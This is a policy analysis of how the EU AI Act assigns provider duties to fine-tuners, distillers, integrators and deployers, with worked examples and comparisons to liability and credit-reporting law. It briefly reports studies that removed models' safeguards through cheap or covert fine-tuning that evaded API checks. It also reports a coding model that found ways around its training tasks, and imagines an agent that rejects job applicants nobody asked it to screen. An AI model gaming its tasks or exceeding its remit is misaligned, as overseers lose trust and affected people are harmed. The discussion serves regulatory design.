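A compute threshold works if firms that train more also change the risk more, but that link is weak when fine-tuning removes safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite two studies, from 2023 and 2024, in which researchers undid the safety training of open models at relatively low cost while largely preserving the models' capabilities. In another 2024 study, Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its API to act on harmful instructions, and evaded the checks on both the training data and the model's inputs and outputs. The models in these experiments are now old, and developers have been working on sturdier safeguards since. But the experiments show that a fine-tuner can make a model much more dangerous with far less than a third of the model's original training compute.

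A fine-tune can also change behaviour that nobody would call a safeguard. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), a proposal for reporting how updates affect a model, gives the example of a model that recommended urgent medical care in 29.0% of cases before fine-tuning and 10.8% after. When the analysts restored part of the original model's internal activity, the rate recovered to 22.6%, which suggests that the fine-tuning had disturbed that part. They had not examined versions saved during training, so they could not tell how little training it took to cause the drop, and anyone setting a compute threshold has to assume an answer to that question.

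A model's capabilities can also improve with little additional compute. Many of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied gave gains equivalent to increasing training compute more than twentyfold, while the Commission's threshold corresponds to an increase of only a third. However, these gains were on particular benchmarks, and some came from better prompts or from giving the model tools, neither of which requires changing the model.

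*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that thresholds based on training compute don't count the compute a model uses when it answers. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below one of these thresholds, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and letting the model compute for longer before it answers.

The capability of the base model also matters, and fine-tuners now start from very capable models. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies were already using Chinese open-weight models widely, partly because of their near-frontier performance. Removing the refusals from a weak model adds little danger because the model couldn't help much with an attack. The same small fine-tune of a near-frontier model could give the public capabilities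 that the original developer had tried to withhold.

Suppose Firm E downloads A's model, trains it briefly to stop refusing dangerous requests and publishes the result. E has barely changed what the model can do, and it hasn't changed the model's systemic risk because A's model isn't classed as having any. E is therefore not a provider under the Commission's test. Unlike B, which has duties for its recruitment system, E has published only a model, so it may have no duties under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Even if E counted as a model provider, its only duty would be documentation.

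### A coding model with most of its training downstream

The one-third test works best for heavy retraining, such as that done by the software company Cursor. It built its Composer coding models on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In March 2026 a Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). For its successor, Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* page puts the company's own share of the compute at 85%.

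A fine-tuner reaches the Commission's one-third threshold when its training accounts for a quarter of the combined compute. Cursor used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as went into the original model, well past the threshold. For Composer 2.5 it used about 5.7 times as much, or 17 times the threshold.

If Cursor supplies Composer in the EU, it is probably the provider of a new model. Cursor offers Composer 2.5 only inside its own products, but the Commission treats a model as being on the EU market when its provider builds it into a product sold there. Cursor could argue that a model trained for coding is not general-purpose, but that would be hard to show for a model built on a general one, unless the extra training had destroyed most of its other abilities.

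Cursor hasn't published the total compute, so outsiders can't tell from these shares whether Composer 2.5 passes the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. It would if training Kimi K2.5 took more than 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about half the figure for A's model.

The extra training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, from 61.7% for Composer 2 to 69.3% for Composer 2.5. That was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 but well below the 82.7% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model's behaviour also changed in less welcome ways. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model found increasingly sophisticated ways around its training tasks. In one task, it had to rebuild a feature missing from some software, and it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

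Moonshot could hardly have predicted this, whereas Cursor noticed it with its own monitoring tools. This supports the Commission's reason for making those who heavily modify a model responsible for the result. A large share of compute is good evidence that a model has changed, but the model may have changed even if the share is small.

The test also depends on firms disclosing which model they started from. Cursor did not confirm that it had used Kimi until users found references to it in Composer 2. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no regime has an independent technical way to verify reported training compute, or to check whether a developer got around a threshold through fine-tuning or distillation. Composer may not remain an example for long, because Cursor is training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI and may drop Chinese models because of the geopolitical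 risk (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). Cursor would be the original developer of a model it trained from scratch, so the one-third test would not apply.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a more capable "teacher". Suppose B uses A's model as the teacher and trains a new 7-billion-parameter student on 500 billion tokens of its output:

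6 × (7 × 10^9) × (500 × 10^9) = 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP

The Commission does not count the compute A used to train the teacher. B's student is therefore at about a fifth of the 10^23 threshold for a general-purpose model, although its teacher took 140 times as much compute to train. B would be a model provider only if the student were exceptionally general for its size.

The one-third test doesn't apply to B either, because B started with a new set of parameters and hasn't modified A's model. If B had started from another firm's small model, the test would compare B's training compute with the compute used to train that model, and the teacher's compute wouldn't count. If A produced the same student itself, the Commission would probably treat it as part of A's existing model, and A's duties would cover it.

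Distillation is common enough that it matters whether the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. There are reasons to exclude the teacher's compute, since a student may learn only a small part of what its teacher can do, and the student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher's developer used. But if it is excluded, a small compute total is very little evidence of what the student can do, and testing the student would be more informative.

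### Successive fine-tunes

Several firms often modify an open model in turn. Suppose B trains A's model further, using 20% of A's original compute, and publishes the result. C then adds the same amount of training to B's version, and D adds the same amount to C's. D's model has had 60% more training compute than A's, but no single firm has crossed the one-third threshold.

The Commission compares each modification with "the original model" but doesn't explain whether that means A's model or the one the fine-tuner received. The second reading is more lenient because the base grows at each step, which makes the three shares 20%, 17% and 14%.

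A single firm can create the same problem. Cursor uses interactions with real users to improve Composer and releases new versions several times a day. If each update counted separately, none would come close to the one-third threshold, however much the model changed over a year. A firm that wanted to avoid the threshold could also divide one large training run among its subsidiaries.

The Commission could fix this by adding up the compute used for all modifications since the last version that had a provider. The firm whose training took the total past a third would become the new provider. This would work only if each fine-tuner passed on a record of the compute used so far. It would be harsh on a firm that added the final 1%, but tolerable for an ordinary model, because the new provider would have to document only its own changes. For a model with systemic risk, a regulator would need to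 look at who had caused the change.

### Fine-tuning on someone else's servers

B might never receive A's weights. Many developers fine-tune models on their own servers with training data the customer uploads, then give the customer access through an API. In a footnote to its guidelines, the European Commission leaves open whether the developer or the customer has modified the model in this case, but suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

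If that factor is decisive, A is the modifier, the customer's fine-tune becomes part of A's own model, and B can't become a model provider however much compute it pays for. More recent answers from the Commission's AI Office also tie responsibility to the degree of modification and to operational control, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

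Making the developer responsible for a customer's fine-tune is practical because the developer can test the model before and after, refuse suspicious data and withdraw access. But the customer chose the data and knows what the model is for, and the developer may be running thousands of these jobs. The covert fine-tuning of GPT-4 also showed that a customer can hide its purpose from the developer. Control over the weights is a sensible starting point for assigning responsibility, but a customer that deliberately misled the developer about its data should still be held responsible.

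Composer involved a third company, Fireworks AI. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot stated that Cursor had used Kimi through Fireworks' training and hosting platform under an authorised commercial partnership. Fireworks supplied the infrastructure, but Cursor designed the training and sells the result. Treating Fireworks as the modifier because it hosted the weights would give the duties to the company that knew least about the change. "Control" should therefore mean the power to decide how the weights change and who may use them.

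### Other possible triggers

Williams and colleagues suggest that a criterion for regulating fine-tuners should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many people. Compute does well at limiting how many people are covered and is fairly easy for the fine-tuner to measure, but it does worst at tracking risk.

A law could instead base the decision on the type of modification. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes such a proposal by Hacker and Holweg. They class system prompts, connecting a model to searchable documents, and fine-tuning with minor adjustments as insubstantial. They class fine-tuning with substantial adjustments, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) as substantial. A firm would often know before starting work whether its modification counted as substantial. But for fine-tuning,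 the most common case, the proposal still needs a way to distinguish minor adjustments from substantial ones.

Another approach is to measure how the model has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's research centre, propose scoring the original and the modified model on several broad capabilities and adding up the differences:

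distance = |change in capability 1| + |change in capability 2| + …

If scores on four capabilities went from 60, 70, 55 and 50 to 60, 72, 55 and 65, the distance would be 0 + 2 + 0 + 15 = 17. A regulator would have to decide how large the distance must be for the result to count as a new model, which Pacchiardi and colleagues leave open as a policy choice.

This measure suits chains of fine-tunes because a regulator can compare the latest version directly with A's original. If each step changes different capabilities, or moves the same ones in the same direction, the distances between successive versions add up exactly to the total distance from the original. The measure would also detect a cheap fine-tune that greatly improved a model's skills.

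It would miss Firm E, however, because a model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests may score the same on every capability, giving a distance of zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities (how it tends to behave) can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring this to future work. They also discuss comparing the two models' answers to individual questions, but prefer capability scores because general-purpose models are defined by their range. Comparing answers looks more promising for finding weakened safeguards, provided the questions are about safety.

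A trigger based on safeguards would do this directly. A would publish its model's results on a standard set of refusal tests, and a fine-tuner whose version did much worse on them would take on extra duties. Williams and colleagues suggest a broader version, in which a fine-tuner is covered if the original developer's safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, no longer holds for the modified model. Both versions depend on A publishing a baseline. Neither should treat every drop in refusals as harmful, because some models refuse reasonable requests and a fine-tuner may be correcting that.

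Lawmakers could also list dangerous domains, such as biological and chemical weapons, and treat anyone who trains a model on specialist material about them as a provider. Because the rule would apply to training runs of any size, it would be hard to avoid by using less compute. But lawmakers would have to define the material carefully, and the rule would also cover researchers building defences. It would miss general damage to safeguards, which can happen even when the training data is harmless.

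| Trigger | Works well for | Works badly for |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | Heavy retraining, as with Composer | Cheap removal of safeguards, and distillation |
| Type of modification | Telling firms where they stand in advance | Separating minor from major fine-tuning |
| Measured change in capability | New skills and chains of fine-tunes | Changes in what a model refuses |
| Weakened safeguards | Firm E, and accidental damage | Models whose developers publish no test results |
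| Training in a listed domain | Small but dangerous training runs | Defensive research and general damage |

No single trigger covers heavy retraining and safeguard removal that takes little compute equally well. A law could keep the one-third compute test for heavy retraining and add a test for whether a modification removes safeguards.

### The case for light duties

Any trigger broad enough to include Firm E will also include many harmless fine-tuners. Williams and colleagues compare three responses: regulating fine-tuners directly, making the original developers reduce the risk of harmful modifications, and relying on guidance and existing liability law.

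Regulating fine-tuners lets an authority act against the firm that caused the problem. But there are thousands of them, from individuals to multinationals, and compliance costs fall hardest on the smallest. Some would leave the market and others would ignore the rules, expecting nobody to check.

Putting the duties on original developers keeps the number of regulated firms small. A developer that offers fine-tuning through an API could vet customers, watch for attempts to weaken safeguards, and block or check training runs above a set size, such as 10% of the original training compute. It could also leave a safety margin for the changes it expects others to make. A developer that releases open weights loses most of these controls upon release, but it can still test beforehand how easily others could remove its safeguards.

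Williams and colleagues expect some regulation of original developers to be necessary. They recommend voluntary guidance for both original developers and fine-tuners, and targeted duties for fine-tuners who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. They also see a use for light duties such as registration and documentation, which would let regulators see who is modifying models and whether stricter rules are needed.

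A mistake in setting the threshold also does less harm when the duties are light. If crossing it triggers a full systemic-risk assessment, a legislature has to set it high enough to spare ordinary fine-tuners, and so it misses cases like Firm E. The threshold can be much lower if the only duty is to run a standard safety test and record the result. For example, a law could require any business that changes a model's weights and supplies the modified model to name the original model, run the same refusal tests before and after the change, and publish the difference. Fuller duties would follow only if the results were bad or the original model had systemic risk.

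The testing burden seems manageable. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), which proposes auditing a fine-tuning recipe by examining several training runs, found that a full audit took minutes to hours of compute for recipes like the ones it studied. Access to the model mattered more than computing power for these recipes. Larger models and broader tests would need more compute, and someone would have to maintain the tests so that firms could not train their models to pass them.

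A light duty would not stop someone who deliberately removes safeguards and publishes the model anonymously. It would be more effective with firms like B, which can weaken A's refusals by accident. B uses 0.3% of the original compute. It has no commercial reason to test whether its recruitment tool will help with a cyberattack, and under the Commission's test, fine-tuning gives it no legal reason to do so.

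## Deciding when an integrator or deployer takes on the provider's duties

A firm can become the provider of a high-risk AI system without training a model or writing any code. Article 25 of the EU AI Act sets out four ways this can happen. Three apply to distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties, including integrators, and the fourth applies to product manufacturers. The new provider takes on a provider's duties, including the conformity assessment.

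### Four ways to become the provider

The simplest way for a firm to take on the provider's duties is to rebrand a product. Under Article 25(1)(a), in the European Commission's consolidated text, a firm becomes the provider if it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. If a staffing agency sells B's recruitment tool under its own logo, the agency becomes the provider even though it has changed nothing inside the tool.

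Article 25(1)(b) applies to a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system, if the system remains high-risk. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

Under Article 25(1)(c), a firm becomes the provider if it takes a system that is not classed as high-risk and changes its purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. This can happen without any change to the software, as when an employer uses Firm D's document tool to rank job applicants.

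Article 25(3) covers AI safety components in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The manufacturer becomes the AI system's provider if the system reaches the market with the product under the manufacturer's name, or goes into service under that name after the product is on the market. A company that buys an AI module for spotting dangerous doses and sells it inside its own brand of infusion pump is therefore the module's provider.

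| Trigger | Conduct or label? | Does the text give way to a contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Name on a high-risk system, 25(1)(a) | Label | Yes |
| Substantial modification, 25(1)(b) | Conduct, compared with the first conformity assessment | No |
| Change of purpose, 25(1)(c) | Conduct, compared with the purpose the first provider stated | No |
| Safety component in a product, 25(3) | Label, combined with supplying the product | No |

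The two conduct triggers still depend partly on documentation. Two employers could make identical changes to similar tools and only one become a provider, because the other's vendor had foreseen the change in its conformity assessment.

### When a contract overrides the name

The name trigger applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated". The most natural reading is that the staffing agency and B can agree that B keeps the provider's duties, even if the tool carries the agency's logo. This is sensible because B built the tool.

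On a narrower reading, the contract only settles matters between the two firms. The agency would still answer to the authorities and could then claim its costs from B. The wording fits the first reading better, since it refers to allocating the obligations themselves, but a regulator might prefer the narrower one because it can see the logo but not the private contract.

Even on the first reading, an agreement has to give the duties to somebody. If the agency's contract states that the agency is not the provider, but B has not agreed to remain one, the contract does not allocate the duties. Article 25(2) also has a drafting problem, because it releases the first provider whenever one of the triggers in paragraph 1 occurs. Read literally, it would release B once the agency put its logo on the tool, even if B had agreed to keep the duties, and the tool might have no provider. Article 25(2)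 makes sense only if it does not apply when the contract leaves the duties with B.

The triggers for modification and change of purpose contain no clause that lets the parties reassign the provider's duties by contract. An employer that substantially modifies a supplier's tool can pay the supplier to do the testing, but the employer is still the provider if the supplier does it badly.

### A retailer's recruitment tool

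The most detailed worked examples are in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), which Daniel Schnurr wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. Its series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although the paper attributes its views to Schnurr alone. Companies that sell frequently updated software benefit if few updates count as substantial, and the paper warns against reading that term broadly. Its examples are also useful to those who prefer a broad reading.

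In the main example, a retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department later uses the system to assess employees for promotion, feeding it performance reviews and attendance records. The department also adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings and recommends who would fit the job. If the vendor's conformity assessment did not anticipate these changes, CERRE thinks they would likely count as a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. That seems right, because promotion is a separate use on the Act's high-risk list and nobody had tested the system on attendance data or video.

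CERRE then describes four smaller changes, each of which is harder to classify.

In one case, the retailer leaves the system unchanged but uses it for every job it advertises. The system was already meant for recruitment, so the retailer is expanding a listed use, not moving to another. But the Act's definition of intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use, and the vendor had assessed the tool against a profile for entry-level shop work. Choosing shift supervisors might stay close enough to that profile, but choosing accountants probably would not.

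The retailer might instead retrain the model on the latest twelve months of applications. This is routine, but it can change how well the system performs for different groups of people. Suppose the vendor's assessment allowed annual retraining as long as the shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women stayed within three percentage points of each other. If the retrained model had a gap of six points, it would fall outside the plan, and the retailer could become the provider even though it regarded the retraining as maintenance.

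In another variant, the retailer's personnel department only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using controls the vendor supplied. The vendor presumably expects customers to use these controls, so the retailer should normally remain a deployer. However, this applies only to settings the vendor has assessed. Otherwise a vendor could keep its customers from ever becoming providers by letting them set every weight to any value, even if it hadn't tested the results.

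In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, and this significantly affects accuracy. The vendor is already the provider, so nobody takes over that role. But if the replacement is a substantial modification, the result counts as a new system under the Act, and the vendor must put it through another conformity assessment. Higher average accuracy would not be enough to decide whether the modification is substantial, because the new model could still be worse for some applicants.

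All four answers depend on how much the vendor's first assessment covers, which CERRE calls a strategic choice. A vendor that assesses many jobs, settings and retraining schedules in advance does more work before the first sale and leaves its customers less to do later. A narrow assessment saves the vendor money but makes its customers more likely to become providers. A retailer should therefore ask what the assessment covers before buying the system.

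### Where routine maintenance ends

The Act exempts changes to systems that keep learning after sale, if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them. Other updates need a general test, such as the one in the EU's Blue Guide on product rules. Under CERRE's simplified version of that test, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, either creates a new hazard or increases the risk, and requires new protective measures. The Blue Guide treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. It also allows a firm to reuse earlier tests and documents for parts of the product that the change did not affect, which reduces the work of a new assessment.

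CERRE wants the Commission to add lists of changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical device software already does. It also suggests a periodic check on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. The check would matter for the retailer, which might retrain the model, alter the weights and add new tasks over three years without any single change being substantial. Besides its planned guidelines on Article 25, the Commission must produce guidelines on substantial modification, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 96* text.

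### Four systems in one hospital

Another of CERRE's examples shows how risk can increase even when nobody has substantially modified a system. A hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors. Before an operation, a risk-scoring system estimates the patient's chance of dying or having a major complication within 30 days. An anaesthesia system uses this score when suggesting doses. On the ward, an alarm system uses the score to set its thresholds, with looser ones for low-risk patients so that staff get fewer false alarms. A fourth system uses the alarm system's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

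The vendor of the risk score recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of the other systems validated them with the old scores. Suppose the ward alarm treats anyone with a score above 10% as high-risk. An 80-year-old who used to score 12% now scores 9%, so the alarm uses looser thresholds for that patient. The new score may be correct, but nobody has checked whether the looser thresholds are safe for patients like this one.

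Article 25(1) gives no clear answer here. The hospital connected the systems but did not make the update. The vendor of the risk score made the update but may not know which other products use the score, and the vendor of the alarm did nothing.

Making the hospital the provider of the whole chain would give the role to the organisation that chose the connections, but would also require it to assess four products whose workings it may not understand. A more practical rule would require the hospital to tell each vendor which systems use that vendor's output, and require the vendor to warn the hospital before recalibrating. As CERRE notes, the Act's rules on monitoring systems after sale already require providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The vendor of the risk score therefore has a duty to carry out analysis that could reveal the problem, even if the update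 makes nobody a new provider.

### Building a recruiting tool on a general model

In a simpler case, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description, CVs and a carefully written prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. CERRE concludes that the company becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c), because it has given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose.

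Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, reaches the same conclusion more directly. On this view, a software firm that integrates a foundation model into a personnel screening system is the provider of that system under the Act's ordinary definition, so it does not have to take over the role from anyone.

Which explanation applies affects how much help the company gets. If it has changed the purpose of someone else's system, Article 25(2) normally requires the first provider to cooperate with it. If it has built a new system with a bought-in component, it has to rely on its written agreement with the supplier and on the documentation that model providers owe to integrators. The Commission could prevent disputes by stating which explanation applies when a company uses a chat system through an API.

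### Office staff who use a general assistant

The line is much less clear if an employer gives all its staff a general assistant. In CERRE's example, the personnel department still screens and ranks applicants by hand, but its staff use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts. Some also ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees.

DLA Piper explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, whether a hiring tool is high-risk depends mainly on whether it materially influences the decision. Tools that rank candidates typically do, but tools that structure CV data, find duplicates or plan interviews can fall outside the high-risk class if they do not affect who gets the job.

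Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), human involvement, such as a recruiter's, can help show that a system's task is only preparatory, but a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification just by requiring a person to take part. The exemption for preparatory tasks does not apply if the system profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating someone's likely performance at work.

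Summarizing a CV looks preparatory if the recruiter then reads the CV in full. A table comparing twelve applicants, from which the recruiter picks four to interview, functions much like a ranking and may involve profiling. Many employees will use the same assistant for both tasks in the same afternoon.

Even if the comparison is a high-risk use, Article 25(1)(c) applies only if someone has changed the assistant's intended purpose. DLA Piper argues that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its purpose and may therefore become the provider. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, under which the provider's own materials determine the intended purpose. It is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, under which a broadly marketed assistant may already be high-risk. If it is, the employer has changed nothing and should be only a deployer.

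The phrase "has not been classified as high-risk" could refer to the assistant's correct legal status or to the seller's own classification. On the first reading, an assistant that was always high-risk falls outside Article 25(1)(c). On the second, a seller that wrongly classified its assistant as not high-risk could pass the provider's duties to every employer that used it for recruitment. The first reading is better because the second would reward the seller's mistake.

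A reasonable rule would treat an employer as a provider only when the organisation has decided to give the assistant a new purpose. One recruiter who tries out a ranking prompt against company policy should not turn the company into a provider. But if the head of personnel circulates that prompt and tells staff to use it for every vacancy, the company has made that decision. It has also done so if managers know that staff routinely choose interviewees this way and let them continue.

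A low threshold would place a heavy burden on the employer, which would be responsible for a conformity assessment of an assistant it did not build, running on a model it probably can't inspect. CERRE fears that many deployers would become providers, including universities whose teachers use an assistant to draft exams and sample answers before marking by hand. A high threshold could leave informal comparisons of applicants outside the provider's duties, even though applicants can lose a job because of one as easily as because of a purpose-built ranking.

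### Agents and combined systems

An AI agent can plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision, such as searching files, using other software and sending messages. This makes it harder to identify who changed its purpose. Suppose a manager asks an agent to clear a backlog of email and fill next week's calendar. The inbox contains 200 applications for a vacancy. The agent picks ten applicants, invites them to interviews and sends the others a rejection.

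The agent has done what a high-risk recruitment system does, although the manager did not ask it to select candidates and its seller may never have mentioned hiring. Article 25(1)(c) applies to a third party that modifies a system's purpose. CERRE considers the provision poorly suited to cases where the effective purpose emerges from the agent's own behaviour rather than from anyone's decision to deploy it that way.

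The draft guidelines also cover firms that divide a high-risk task among several components. The European Commission would treat the components as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. For example, one agent might extract skills from CVs, another compare them with the job description, and a third book interviews for the closest matches. The provider could not exempt the extraction agent by arguing that its task was only preparatory. A calendar agent that booked interviews only after a person had chosen the candidates could stay outside the high-risk class if it were separable from the rest.

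This makes it harder to avoid the rules through clever design, but the European Commission applies this approach to linked agents only when they jointly serve "an intended high-risk purpose". The agent that cleared the manager's inbox had no such purpose unless its seller's materials included one. The draft also limits the approach to the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, so it does not settle how the hospital's medical devices should be treated.

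Treating several agents as one system leaves open who that system's provider is. If one company sells the three recruitment agents as a package, that company is the obvious candidate. If an employer buys them separately and connects them to choose its own staff, the employer has probably put a new system into service for its own use. If the agents find and call each other and nobody planned the combination, there may be no firm that fits the definition of a provider.

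For unplanned cases, it would be better to ask who could have prevented the action. The seller decides whether its agent can make selections about people without approval, and the employer decides whether the agent can access job applications and send rejections. A rule could require the seller to build in an approval step for decisions on the high-risk list, and make the employer responsible if it turned that step off or ignored the agent repeatedly selecting people. Neither duty would require proof that anyone intended the agent to recruit.

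### Releasing the first provider

Once another party becomes the provider under Article 25(1), the first provider "shall no longer be considered to be a provider of that specific AI system". The release covers only that system, so if B sells its tool to 500 employers and one substantially modifies its copy, B is still the provider for the other 499. A first provider that also supplies the general-purpose model inside the system keeps its separate duties as a model provider.

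Under credit-reporting law, resellers, credit bureaus and furnishers each keep their own duties. If a person disputes an entry in a merged report, the reseller has five business days to decide whether it caused the error. If it did not, it must pass the dispute to the bureau that supplied the entry.

The best argument for release is that a firm should not answer for changes it did not make. Teichmann describes control as one of the principles behind the Act, so that an actor's responsibility for preventing harm increases with its control over a system's design or functioning. B has no control over the retailer's decision to add video analysis. If B remained the provider of the altered system, it would have to supervise its customers or forbid them to change anything. Having a single provider also gives the authorities one firm to contact and prevents each firm from assuming that the other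 has done the testing.

But control is also a reason to object to a full release. Suppose B's tool has always undervalued part-time experience. The retailer adds video analysis and becomes the provider of the entire system, which makes it responsible for a flaw that B created and is better able to fix. B must disclose the flaw if it knows about it, but is no longer responsible as the provider for looking for such flaws in that copy. CERRE adds that the Act does not appear to require a modifier to notify the original provider. B might therefore not know that the retailer has taken over, or that B now has a new provider to help.

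Releasing the original provider from its duties is hardest to justify after a rebranding, because B still understands its tool as well as before, yet the provider's role moves to the staffing agency unless a contract prevents it. A full release does less harm when a firm changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk. The original provider had no high-risk duties for that system, so the release mainly keeps it from acquiring such duties through another firm's decision.

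Cumulative roles work well in credit reporting partly because a false entry can usually be traced to its source, such as the bank that reported a late payment. When a modified AI system ranks an applicant badly, the cause may lie in the original training, the new data or the way they interact, and the two firms could argue about it for months while the applicant waits. Making the roles fully cumulative would also make both firms pay to assess the same system.

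A drafter could combine the approaches. A firm that substantially modifies a system would become the provider of the whole system, while the first provider would keep its duties for the unmodified parts. After a rebranding, both firms would be providers. Their contract could divide the work, but both would remain responsible to the authorities. This would cost more than the current rule, but mainly for firms that already hold the relevant documents.

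### Who pays after a modification

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) comes close to this combination when a defective product injures someone. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market or go into service after that date.

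Under the directive, a firm counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where product-safety law already defines a substantial modification, the directive uses that definition, so the AI Act's test will probably decide many cases involving high-risk systems. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must create a hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

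Suppose a company adapts the hospital's ward alarm for children and sells the new version without involving the original manufacturer. If a child is harmed because the alarm's thresholds are wrong for that age group, the company is liable as a manufacturer. If the alarm instead failed because of an old fault in how it reads sensors, the company can escape liability by showing that its modification did not affect that part. The original manufacturer can still be liable for a fault that was there when it sold the alarm. If both firms are liable for the same harm, the child's family can claim the full amount from either.

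The directive also treats a firm as a manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its name on the product. The firm can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person, though firms can agree among themselves who finally bears the cost. By contrast, the AI Act's rule for firms that put their name on a system lets them allocate the provider's duties among themselves.

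The directive's protection is much narrower than the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and some damage to property and data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. It would help a patient whose ward alarm failed, but an applicant who lost a job because of the retailer's video feature would have to rely on other laws.

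## Matching each duty to the actor able to carry it out

Safety obligations should prevent harm, while liability rules decide who pays after a product has caused it. An obligation can prevent harm only if the firm that owes it is able to carry it out. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) recommends that responsibility follow "the actors best placed to manage risk". A firm can be well placed because it controls the source of the danger, knows most about it, can prevent harm at the lowest cost or earns the most from the activity, and these reasons often point to different firms.

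### Control, knowledge, cost and profit

Suppose Firm A's open-weight model can help with cyberattacks once someone removes its refusals. A knows most about this danger but can't change copies that others have downloaded. Firm B can change its own copy and earns money from it, while A gave the model away. B's control and profit are therefore reasons to make B responsible for addressing the danger, while A's knowledge is a reason to make A responsible. Cost is another reason to choose A, because A can hire security specialists once before release, whereas every firm that fine-tuned the model would have to hire its own.

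The firm able to find a fault most cheaply can also differ between similar faults. If B's recruitment tool undervalues part-time work, B might find the problem with one €40,000 test, whereas 500 employers spending €2,000 each to look for it would spend €1 million in total. But if the fault arises because employer C's payroll software exports part-time jobs as gaps in employment, C could notice it by reading a few files, while B would have to study the records of all 500 customers.

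The firm that can prevent harm most easily may have little reason to do so. C could easily check a sample of rejected applications, but it gains little from learning that it turned away good candidates, and the results might help someone sue. A duty is most useful in cases like this, because the firm would not do the work otherwise.

The control and knowledge needed to carry out a duty may be split among firms. Williams and colleagues note that fine-tuners may lack the access or information to deal with risks they have created, while original developers can't predict every change others will make.

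A sensible approach is to assign duties by control first, because a law can transfer information and money between firms more easily than it can transfer control. The firm that can change the outcome should have the duty, and firms with relevant information should have to share it with that firm. If several firms could act, the one that can do so at the lowest cost normally should. Profit should count more in deciding who pays for the work than in deciding who does it.

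This order needs a qualification for firms that give up control. A could have tested and changed its model before publishing the weights, so its duties should depend on what it could do then. Otherwise a developer could escape its duties by releasing its model in a way that made it impossible to correct later.

### How credit-reporting law divides the work

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives consumer reporting agencies, furnishers and users different duties, and each duty requires only information that the firm has or can get.

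A credit reporting agency can compare entries, notice when two people with the same name share a file, and change the reports it sends out, but it can't know whether a borrower missed a payment. Its duty is therefore to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, and an inaccurate report does not by itself breach that duty.

The bank that reported the missed payment has the original records, so it must investigate when the agency passes on a dispute, and correct the entry if it was wrong. This duty depends on the borrower, who is often the first to see the mistake. According to the FTC staff report, the 1996 amendments also required the agency to send the borrower the result in writing within five days of finishing its investigation, and limited its ability to restore deleted entries.

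A user that refuses someone a loan or a job because of a consumer report must send an adverse-action notice, which names the agency and explains the right to dispute the report. To do this, the user needs to know only what it decided and that the report played a part, not whether the report is accurate. The notice costs little to send, but without it the person may never learn that there is a report to dispute. The FTC brought cases against the telephone companies Sprint and AT&T for failing to send these notices when they demanded deposits or capped customers' charges, and against the employer Imperial Palace for failing to send them when it denied or withdrew job offers.

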